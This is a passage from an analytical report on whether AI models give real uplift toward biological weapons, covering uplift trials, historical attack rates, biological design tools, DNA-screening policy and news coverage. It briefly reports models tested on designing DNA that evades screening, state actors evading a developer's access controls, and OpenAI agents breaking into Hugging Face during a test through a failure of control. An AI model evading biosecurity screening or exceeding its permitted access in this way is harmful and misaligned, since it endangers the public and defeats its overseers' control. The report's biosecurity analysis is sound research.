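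Newer models also still make mistakes in this kind of reasoning. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from 149 changes that scientists made to published laboratory procedures during real work. Claude Opus 5 earned 59% of the available marks, and the other eight models earned between 34% and 47%. Scientists make such changes routinely, so the result suggests that models are less reliable on ordinary laboratory work than their scores on famous tests imply. However, this was a written test, and nobody did laboratory work as part of it.

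SecureBio has a stake in this debate because it created the Virology Capabilities Test, and a null result in the laboratory makes that test look less relevant to real danger. Its staff also advised Active Site on the trial. The recount is based on notebook records of what people used, so it depends less on opinion than the forecast about newer models does.

### How much of a barrier is practical skill?

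Sceptics had long argued that a novice with a chatbot would still lack the tacit knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes more than having the right genetic material. The article adds that nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to diagnose and fix a delicate experiment that has failed.

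In October 2026 SecureBio scientists argued that people rely too heavily on this barrier. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate how long a beginner needs to learn each one:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
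| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the last of these is a real barrier, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills that many people already have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and each year some 7,500 students, including high school students, enter an international competition in biological engineering.

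Active Site's trial supports them on the basics. Without a teacher or a chatbot, 78% of the internet group learned to measure liquids to a demanding standard, and more than half kept cells alive through the required number of stages. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Cell culture took the typical member of the group 45 days, which fits the estimate of weeks to months.

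The figures on students are weaker evidence because most biology graduates learned from teachers in equipped laboratories, and competition teams have supervisors. The figures show that many people can learn the skills, but not that someone working alone could. Most participants in the trial also failed the harder tasks, even though Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials.

The main disagreement is over whether the easiest dangerous route needs only the easy skills. Jia and colleagues base their judgement on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Nobody could safely test that judgement in a trial or publish the details that would prove it, so outsiders have to decide which specialists to believe.

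Even if Jia and colleagues are right, their argument does not show that AI is what makes the laboratory work feasible. If people can learn basic techniques in a few weeks from free videos, those techniques are a weak barrier, but a chatbot also adds little to the videos. LLMs could help most in the last two rows of the table, by supplying judgement that otherwise takes years to develop. Written tests suggest that models are good at supplying it. Active Site's trial offers little evidence either way, because most of the novices never got far enough for expert troubleshooting to matter.

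The reanalysis further weakens the case of the many sceptics who took the trial as proof that tacit knowledge was the obstacle. In the LLM group, 31 people failed at DNA assembly with a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were, so their results cannot show whether they also lacked the practical skill.

### The trials that are missing

There seems to be no published wet-lab trial in which people used models released in 2026, and none that randomly assigned trained biologists to work with or without an LLM. Together, these gaps cover much of what policymakers would want to know.

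Biologists can recognise a model's wrong answers and ask it better questions. In OpenAI's study of early 2024, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, although the experts also had a less restricted version. Hong and colleagues point to recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster, and suggest that the novices in their own trial may have gained so little because they lacked expertise. If so, a trial with novices underestimates how much AI would help someone with a biology degree who wanted to cause harm.

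Repeating the Active Site trial with newer models would be expensive and slow. If about 6.6% of the internet group again finished the core sequence, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as before, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Active Site's last session was in August 2025 and the results came out the following February, by which time the developers had released better models.

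A trial of DNA assembly alone would be more practical. If newer models raised the success rate from the internet group's 18% to the 32% that correct plans might have produced, about 120 people per group would be enough to detect the increase. The trial would directly test whether the better advice of 2026 models improves results in the laboratory, though it would not measure the risk of an attack.

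## Whether lack of knowledge is what stops attackers

A future chatbot that got novices through the laboratory work that most people in Active Site's trial failed to complete would still add little risk if almost nobody wants to carry out an attack, or if something other than lack of skill stops those who do.

### Few attacks, and mostly crude ones

Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Lentzos and colleagues describe the attacks by violent groups as basic, and give the example of a cult that contaminated salad bars with salmonella. Failed plots are more common. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s involving ricin, a plant poison. None caused mass casualties, generally because the toxin was crude.

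The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a motive, a team and money. Righetti cites an estimate that it spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. That is comparable to the estimated costs of the state biological programmes of South Africa ($30 million) and Iraq ($80 million). The cult failed several times to produce biological agents and turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, but could have killed hundreds or more if the cult had known how to release the agent effectively.

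Aum had motive and money and still failed, but that does not show that knowledge was all it lacked. Ouagrham-Gormley compared Aum with four state programmes in a book that Eukaryote Writes Blog summarises. All five produced little of military value despite large budgets, partly because of how they were organised. In a secret programme, for example, senior managers have to trust results that they cannot easily check. An AI model would not make subordinates more honest, but it might let two or three people do the work of a large team. A small group has less to coordinate and fewer people who could expose it.

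The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest something different. They killed five people, more than any other biological attack in modern US history. The FBI's main suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an army biodefence scientist who died before prosecutors charged him. If the FBI was right, one trained person with a laboratory already had enough skill, and motive was rarer than skill. The sender may not have wanted to kill more people, so the death toll does not show how many the sender could have killed. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy points out in CTC Sentinel's *A View from the CT Foxhole* that an attack's impact depends partly on what the attacker is trying to achieve.

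### Why so few trained people attack

American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet almost none of the graduates attack anyone. If skill were the main barrier, one would expect more attacks from people who have it. "Having the skill set doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon," Batalis told Transformer. Swiss life scientists made a similar argument in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), noting that many of the tools had been available for years but that the 2001 anthrax letters were the only large-scale misuse of research up to then. Endy lists the cultural prohibition on using biology as a weapon as the first obstacle, and tacit knowledge later.

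This is good evidence about trained biologists, but a chatbot would spread the skill to people who may be very different from them. An angry person who learns from a chatbot may not have the restraints that a doctoral student has, such as a career to lose and years spent among colleagues who might notice something wrong.

The difficulty of bioterrorism may be one reason so few people try it. Righetti says the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is that it is technically hard and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an online forum post, also attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technical limits, and claims that many people and groups would cause a catastrophe if they could. The post gives no count, and its author admits that its estimates rest on "vibes and heuristics".

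Amodei answered the rarity argument most directly in an essay that Transformer quotes, writing that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He worries that there may be many such people, and that if killing millions became easy, one of them would eventually do it, even if the typical biologist is harmless.

### If the skill became common

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on the number of motivated people. Suppose 2,000 people would try to start an epidemic if they had the skill, and 1 in 1,000 of them has it. Suppose each person with both the motive and the skill has a 1% chance per year of getting past all the other obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police.

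| Motivated people | Share with the skill | People with both | Yearly chance of passing the other obstacles | Average time between attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 1% | 50 years |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 1% | 5 years |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 1% | 5,000 years |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 1% | 500 years |
| 2,000 | 1% | 20 | 0.1% | 50 years |

Making the skill ten times as common makes attacks ten times as frequent, however many motivated people there are. With 2,000 motivated people, that would mean an attack every five years, which would be an emergency, while with 20 it would mean one every 500 years, which might not justify much expense. The historical record barely helps to choose between these two numbers. With the skill still rare, the chance of 25 years without an attack would be 61% with 2,000 motivated people and 99.5% with 20, so going that long without one favours the smaller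 number by only about 1.6 to 1. The last row shows that stronger obstacles elsewhere could cancel the whole effect of spreading the skill.

Righetti used estimates instead of invented numbers, though they still depend heavily on judgement. He assumed that each year about 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try to make a virus as a weapon, compared with 0.03 in a million science graduates and 0.01 in a million others. Multiplying his rounded figures gives the expected number of people per year who would both try and have the laboratory skill to succeed. In his AI scenario, another 10% of science graduates become able to make a virus.

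| Group | People who could afford the equipment | Skilled attackers per year now | Skilled attackers per year in the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 0.006 | 0.13 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Total | About 220 million | 0.017 (1 in 59 years) | 0.19 (1 in 5 years) |

Many of these people would still fail, because police might stop them or the virus might not spread. Biology PhDs now account for about half of the skilled attackers, although they make up less than 0.1% of the population. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for about 70% of the skilled attackers.

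About half of the increase comes from an assumption about motive. Righetti raises the skill of graduates and others, but he also doubles the share of them who would try. If he had left motive unchanged, the total would rise about sixfold instead of elevenfold. A critic could therefore accept everything he says about laboratory skill and still reject much of the increase.

Attackers also need patience. Righetti estimated from past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters that, of the would-be attackers who put in a month's work, about a third would continue for three months and only 8% for a year. A model that helps only after a year of study would therefore help few of them. The estimate also makes the eight-week limit in Active Site's trial look less artificial, since about half of them would have given up by then.

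### Novices, trained people and states

In the model in Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More*, an attack is more likely to come from strong actors when it requires many steps, and from weak actors, who are far more numerous, when it requires few. Sandberg and Nelson assume that the chance of success at each step follows an S-shaped curve, which is low for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and is high for strong ones.

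The number of steps greatly affects who is likely to succeed. Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance at each step and one strong actor has a 90% chance, and all are equally keen to attack. With seven steps, the strong actor can expect almost 5,000 times as many successes as all the weak ones together. With four steps the advantage is less than seven to one, and with three a successful attack is more likely to come from a weak actor. Raising the weak actors' odds has a similar effect to removing steps. If AI raised their chance from 10% to 30% at all seven steps, their expected successes would rise about 2,200-fold, to almost half the strong actor's. If it did so at only three of the seven, the increase would be 27-fold and the strong actor would remain far ahead.

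Montague (2023) took the model to mean that biohackers and disgruntled students, as a group, pose most of the danger, but Sandberg and Nelson's abstract supports this only when few steps remain. According to Montague, Sandberg and Nelson also accepted that one exceptionally hard step might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat.

The model also leaves out differences in motive, which matter most for states. A government can hire experts, so a chatbot's explanations add little. The Soviet Union spent an estimated $35 billion on its programme, which bought far more expertise than any terrorist group has had. But a contagious weapon could infect a state's own population, and according to the forum post, state programmes have historically preferred weapons that do not spread, with the Soviet Union as an exception. Its author attributes more than 80% of the catastrophic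 risk from state programmes to accidental or unauthorised release.

Trained individuals are in between. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. A resentful virologist using AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person using it.

The uplift studies do not address these worries well, because researchers have tested trained biologists mainly on written work and run the largest laboratory trial on novices. RAND's teams of three come closest to a test of organised groups, but they did not have to keep a real conspiracy secret. No published trial seems to cover anything like a state programme. Joe Torres of Active Site told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI most helps people with laboratory experience or people skilled at using AI.

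### Suspects who asked a chatbot

The clearest reported case comes from India, where anti-terrorism police in Gujarat uncovered an alleged ricin plot in November 2025. Alexe, relying on a private firm's assessment, writes that a doctor and two accomplices allegedly planned a mass poisoning under the direction of a handler from a branch of Islamic State. The doctor reportedly consulted ordinary search engines and at least one public chatbot. Investigators concluded that he had not isolated any ricin, despite his medical training. The account does not show that the chatbot gave him more help than the search engines did.

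In October 2025, The Independent's *North Carolina woman accused of using ChatGPT to research deadly drugs* reported on a police affidavit alleging that an American woman had asked ChatGPT about ricin and other poisons. The arrest warrant accused her of spiking her husband's drink with prescription drugs, not with a biological toxin. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 for insufficient evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*. The husband is suing OpenAI and claims that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him, which no court has established.

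Neither case proves that AI brought anyone closer to a biological attack. The five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 may be more worrying, but the company did not treat them as evidence of an imminent threat. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

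Violent people consult chatbots about other weapons. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from a counter-terrorism research centre, counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI since the start of 2025. NBC Los Angeles' *FBI says Palm Springs bombing suspects used AI chat program* (2025) reports that federal authorities said the main suspect in that year's bombing of a California fertility clinic had used an AI program to look up explosives. Former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram described strong enthusiasm for AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the group's use of it remains conventional, though some former members said the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons.

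These cases give some support to each side. People with chatbots still mostly choose familiar weapons, as one would expect if biology is too hard for them or has little appeal. But the cases also show that some of the malicious people in Amodei's argument exist and already ask AI for help. If AI became good enough to help them with biology, some of them would probably discover that it could.

Public cases are also a skewed sample because they include only suspects who were caught. A careful person running an openly released model on a private computer would be much harder to notice.

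### What a quiet record can rule out

The lack of a deliberate epidemic since 2001 is evidence against very high estimates of the risk. If the yearly chance had been 12%, there would have been a 96% chance of at least one by now. But this record cannot show which of the lower estimates that people actually argue about is right. The chance of 25 years without a deliberate epidemic would be 96% at Righetti's figure of 0.15% a year, and 78% at his figure of 1%. Most of those years also came before anyone had a capable chatbot.

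Small attacks are a poor guide to the danger of large ones because death tolls vary so much. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) uses earlier research on biological and chemical terrorism, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is only about three times less likely. If this pattern holds up to a limit of ten million deaths, only about 0.3% of deadly attacks would kill more than 100,000 people, but those few would account for about 90% of all expected deaths. A record of two dozen attacks would have a 93% chance of including none that large.

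The paper rightly calls its own extrapolation "naive". Poisonings and contagious diseases kill in different ways, so the pattern for small attacks may not continue to large ones. The real chance of a catastrophe could be far lower than the formula gives, or higher if AI makes contagious agents easier to produce, and two dozen attacks are too few to tell which.

Failed and crude plots are more informative because there are more of them. The ricin count averages slightly less than one case a year. If AI were leading many more people to attempt biological attacks, that number could rise to three or four a year long before anyone caused an epidemic, and police would probably notice within a few years. Police would then have to check how many suspects had used a chatbot, and whether it had given them anything they could not have found with a search engine.

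## Whether attention went to the right tools, measures and risks

A government can judge the danger of AI-enabled biological weapons correctly and still misdirect its effort. After 2023, testing programmes and company safety rules concentrated on chatbots. But someone who wanted an agent worse than any known one would probably need a biological design tool as well. Both kinds of tool produce only text and data, so making a weapon would still require physical materials.

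### What design tools could do in 2025

In March 2025 the National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, the study that Biden's order had requested. Its committee of specialists reviewed published research and did no experiments. They found that AI tools could already design fairly simple biological structures, such as single molecules, including toxins. The tools had little ability to work out how to make an existing virus more dangerous, and none could design an entirely new virus. The committee thought the main obstacle was a lack of suitable training data, so it advised the government to watch for new datasets that might provide it. It also stressed that someone still has to make and test any design.

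Six months later, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that AI had designed complete, working genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced viable viruses. Bettelheim and Owens describe a Stanford team's August 2026 announcement as the first use of generative AI to create an organism not seen in nature, but the bacteriophage preprint, also largely from Stanford, had made much the same claim eleven months earlier.

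This result partly superseded the National Academies' finding, but less than it might seem. The designs were based on a known bacteriophage with one of the smallest genomes of any virus, and experts in a well-equipped laboratory had to test them to find the 5% that worked. Viruses that infect people are much more complicated, and the developers had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. The work is therefore only weak evidence that these tools can design a human pathogen, though it is good evidence that a statement about what they cannot do may be out of date within a year.

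The third result concerned the software that many companies that make DNA to order use to check for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether four such programs would recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The Microsoft-led team found that the programs missed many of the redesigned versions, some far more than others. After software updates, the programs caught on average 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work.

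Nobody made the proteins, so the study did not show how many would have been harmful. It did show that a design tool can weaken a safeguard unrelated to chatbots, and that defenders could fix most of the weakness once they knew about it. Chatbots may eventually pose a similar problem. According to Transformer, SecureBio tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 and other models could design DNA that both worked and escaped screening. Every model managed one or the other, but none reliably managed both.

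These studies concern the maximum harm that a skilled user might cause, and none of them measured uplift. The trials with novices provide almost no evidence about that maximum.

### How policy treated design tools

Biden's order did address these tools. Its reporting duty applied to general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Design tools are usually much smaller than chatbots, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them all. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train. The table shows which thresholds would cover a model trained with that much computation.

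| Rule | Computing threshold | Covers a model trained with 10²⁴ operations? |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, biological models | 10²³ | Yes |
| Order 14110, other models | 10²⁶ | No |
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | No |

The lower threshold ended when Trump rescinded the order, and none of the later laws in the table has one. This is the clearest case of policy moving away from design tools as the evidence about them grew.

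The loss was smaller than the table suggests, because computing power is a crude guide to biological danger. If the National Academies were right that data is the main obstacle, a small model trained on hazardous data could be more worrying than a large one trained on harmless proteins. The order also required companies to report any safety tests they ran, but didn't require them to run any. Researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens warned in 2026 that developers often released biological models without basic safety assessments. Officials would therefore have learned from the reports that these models existed, but often little about how dangerous they were.

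Officials had a practical reason to start with chatbots. A few large companies make the leading ones and can block dangerous answers or close a user's account. Most design tools are open source, so their developers cannot withdraw them once people have copied them. Transformer cites a finding by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that the potentially dangerous tools are at least as openly available as the harmless ones. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, has proposed that developers give only verified users access to the riskier tools. That could work for new tools but not for those already in circulation.

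The emphasis on chatbots also made sense if novices were the main worry, because they would probably struggle to use specialised biological tools. Even a reporter with a doctorate in neuroscience, writing for the publication Transformer, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and could make little sense of the results. This barrier may not last. Like Sandbrink in 2023, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects general AI models to start running the specialised tools for people, and he thinks this will happen within a few years. Testing chatbots and design tools separately would then miss what they can do together.

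The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, from a review of misuse between December and August, suggest that novices may be the wrong group to concentrate on. The users were not the beginners whom most laboratory trials have studied. In two of the cases, researchers had sought help with experiments to enhance dangerous viruses. Bettelheim and Owens quote Anthropic's conclusion that significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses was "associated with state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". Anthropic acknowledged that intent is hard to judge, and five cases chosen by one company cannot show who poses the greatest danger.

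In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on dangerous biological research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that it replaced rules built around a list of regulated pathogens with rules based on what the research could lead to. This suits AI-designed organisms, which would not be on any list. According to Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, purely computational work remains allowed unless it involves certain foreign entities, but the policy applies once a design leads to a dangerous physical agent. An interagency group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

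CSET points out that a digital design harms nobody until someone makes it. An attacker will not apply for permission to do dangerous research, so for people outside the research system, the remaining control is on the materials.

### Rules for DNA orders from 2023 to 2026

Companies began screening DNA orders voluntarily in the 2000s, after scientists had shown that they could build a virus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the later American rules as a series of reactive steps by companies and government. Biden's order was supposed to make screening mandatory, at least for orders from scientists with federal funding.

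The White House published the resulting framework on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the federal agency for health emergencies, anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that screened. The requirement was due to take effect in April 2025. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

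The deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement. In February 2026 Transformer reported that screening was not required for anyone. Even specialists had trouble telling which rules applied. On 2 October 2026 the lawyer Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard would begin on 13 October. Suppliers would then have to catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences resembled nothing on a government list. The guidance on how to do this had not appeared. Meanwhile, ASPR had been telling readers that the whole framework was due to be revised or replaced.

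The replacement finally came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out how it differs from the framework of 2024:

- NIST will test the screening software and the suppliers, which previously vouched for themselves.
- Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program has not authorised. The earlier framework covered only their sale.
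- Screening programs will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding at once and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work it has to do quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy, but thought some of its terms were vague and its exemption for short sequences left a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy covers benchtop machines only if they are newly made, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any.

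The policy's largest gap is that it binds only people and organisations that take federal research money. A private laboratory or an individual can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each catches 95% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a supplier at random would succeed 24% of the time, while a buyer who deliberately chooses one that does not screen would always succeed. If better software caught 99% of dangerous orders, the first buyer would still succeed 21% of the time and the second would still always succeed. If every supplier screened and caught 95%, either buyer would succeed 5% of the time.

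Most of the people a government would want to stop are in the second group, so who has to screen matters more than how good the software is. Many large suppliers already screen everyone, and Esvelt hopes the federal policy will lead others to do the same. NTI notes that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost of screening.

### Bills in Congress

A bill sponsored by Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, could close this gap by making every DNA supplier screen its orders and customers. It was introduced on 29 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in favour of the bill, says it covers all suppliers selling to American customers and would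 have auditors and testers try to defeat their checks. A related House bill followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

Neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wanted the sponsors to combine them into one bill and pass it early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation.

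Strong opposition from industry does not explain the delay. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of compulsory screening, as did leaders of the companies that make the DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The AI companies have an interest here, since the cost would fall mainly on other businesses. The DNA makers' support is stronger evidence of industry's willingness, although a universal rule would also hold back competitors that save money by not screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists gridlock in Congress and the limited reach of American rules among the main obstacles.

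Those limits matter because about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins is more hopeful, arguing that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Suppliers who don't want to sell to Americans would not have that incentive.

### Did binding measures weaken as the evidence grew?

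Critics of the US government could compare the dates of the DNA rules with those of the studies and conclude that policy had moved in the wrong direction.

| Period | Federal rule on DNA orders | Evidence that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to April 2024 | Ordered, not yet written | Null results from RAND and OpenAI |
| May 2024 to April 2025 | Written, not yet in force | A model outscored most experts on a virology test |
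| May 2025 to early November 2026 | Withdrawn for replacement | AI-designed bacteriophages; gaps in screening; large uplift in writing protocols; no significant uplift in Active Site's laboratory trial |
| From 5 November 2026 | Replacement phased in until October 2027 | A reanalysis blaming part of that null result on the models' bad advice |

Federal rules largely failed to follow the evidence. Between May 2025 and November 2026, research provided several new reasons to check DNA orders, including direct evidence that screening software needed updating, but no federal requirement to check them was in force. The reporting requirement for AI developers had also ended. The evidence was mixed, since the best laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI for novices. But that trial supplied its participants with materials, so its result is no reason to relax checks on people buying them.

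The charge is wrong elsewhere. In the same period, California and New York passed their first binding laws on advanced AI, and the EU's duties for developers took effect. These rules govern the companies that build models, but not who can buy DNA.

After dropping the Biden-era framework, the administration put a biosecurity section in its AI plan of July 2025 and issued the policy on dangerous research a year later, so ChinaTalk overstates its case when it claims that the administration largely stopped paying attention to biosecurity. The administration kept announcing measures against biological risk, but it missed its own deadline for the one that would have applied to every kind of attacker. The new policy is stronger on paper than the one it replaced. But no version of the requirement that Biden ordered in October 2023 will be fully in force until almost four years after his order.

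The delay on screening mattered because the case for screening does not depend on AI. Righetti estimates that small groups and individuals already have a 0.15% chance each year of causing an epidemic, without the feared improvement in AI. If an epidemic costs $1 trillion and universal screening would prevent one in ten, screening is worth $150 million a year even if AI never helps anyone cause one, whereas a chatbot filter would then be worth nothing. A government unsure how much uplift AI gives should therefore have started with screening, and it could have done so in 2023 without waiting for studies of chatbots.

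Other measures have the same advantage. Steph Batalis of CSET told Transformer that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would bring "the most bang for our buck", and David Manheim, who runs a research group on long-term risks, said that the vast majority of what should be done about biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too. Yet in 2025 the Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the federal health department's staff. On this measure, the government became less able to cope with an epidemic while it kept warning about AI-designed pathogens.

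### Biology compared with cyberattacks

By 2026 the evidence of danger from AI was much stronger for hacking than for biology. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The intrusion was real, though it resulted from a failure of control rather than criminal misuse. OpenAI then rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). Its precautionary biology rating for ChatGPT agent in 2025 was one level lower, and no known biological attack has depended on AI.

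People who rank risks by the harm already observed would therefore put hacking first. Officials who rank risks this way can introduce a measure and see whether incidents become rarer, but they react too late to rare disasters. In 2019, for example, a ranking by recent deaths would have placed coronaviruses far below seasonal flu.

Ranking risks by the worst possible harm ignores probability. It would put biology near the top, since a contagious agent could kill millions of people and nobody could recall it after its release. But a government that ranked risks this way would never lower its concern, whatever studies found, because a null result does not change the worst outcome anyone can imagine. It would also have to rank every imaginable cause of human extinction above biological weapons, however unlikely.

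Expected harm takes both size and probability into account, but nobody knows the probability of a major biological attack well. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-assisted hacking costs $5 billion a year and a major biological attack would cost $1 trillion.

| Yearly chance of a major attack added by AI | Expected yearly loss from biology | Larger expected loss | Chance of three years without such an attack |
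|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $100 million | Hacking | 99.97% |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Hacking | 99.7% |
| 0.5% | $5 billion | Equal | 98.5% |
| 1% | $10 billion | Biology | 97.0% |

Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of a major human-caused outbreak, and these span this whole range. Three years without an attack are likely in every row, so the lack of one since 2023 does little to settle which risk deserves more attention.

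The figures rule out ranking biology first merely because its worst case is worse, or last merely because that worst case has not happened. They also suggest giving the two risks different kinds of attention. Frequent attacks on computers justify continuous spending on defence and on helping victims, and the results will show which measures work. The risk of a rare biological catastrophe better justifies inexpensive standing protection, such as DNA screening, and research to narrow the range in the first column.

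By this reasoning, Trump's order of June 2026 was right to make hacking a priority but wrong to make it the only criterion for whether the government examines a model. Adding a biological criterion would take little extra work, since government institutes already run biological tests. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful models for the gravest national security risks.

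In ChinaTalk's view, the Hugging Face attack helped persuade people in Washington that risks from advanced AI, including biological ones, may be more than theoretical. The attack shows that a developer can lose control of its agents and that forecasts of rapid progress deserve some weight. But it offers almost no evidence about whether a model can help someone in a laboratory, so it should raise concern about biological risks only slightly, if at all.

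### What the news covered

Two studies of news coverage suggest that biological weapons did not dominate public debate about AI, despite their prominence in official documents. Both studies cover English-language articles published online between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the early warnings, the Bletchley summit and the first controlled studies.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that described a negative effect of AI. An LLM sorted the effects into categories, and an article could count in more than one.

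| Category | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including child abuse material, hate speech and weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Biological weapons are only one part of the content safety category. Two of the researchers also classified 1,060 of the negative effects by hand and found that 12 (1.1%) concerned violence and extremism. That group covers incitement and the use of AI in war as well as weapons development, so biological weapons probably made up less than 1%. Some stories about AI-made pathogens may have been classified as existential risks, which made up another 3.6%. Even if all of those were about biology, which is very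 unlikely, the total would be under 5%, compared with 13.2% for economic risks.

The same team looked more closely at six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Between 31% and 39% of the articles in each country mentioned malicious use of AI, a category that covers disinformation, cyberattacks and manipulation as well as biological weapons. Right-leaning American outlets gave malicious use the most space, but their articles on it were often about governments using AI to promote left-wing views. Among left-leaning outlets, Allaham and colleagues found "a very few instances" of articles on AI advising terrorists about biological weapons.

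The two studies draw on much the same collection of articles, so they are not independent. Paywalls and missing pages kept out most of the articles the researchers had identified, possibly including specialist coverage that officials read. The LLM that did the sorting in the larger study also made many mistakes, and when it assigned an effect to content safety, its choice matched the researchers' only 58% of the time. These problems probably didn't hide a topic that dominated the news, but the exact percentages deserve little weight. The studies also end before the stronger results and company safeguards of 2025, which may have brought biology more coverage.

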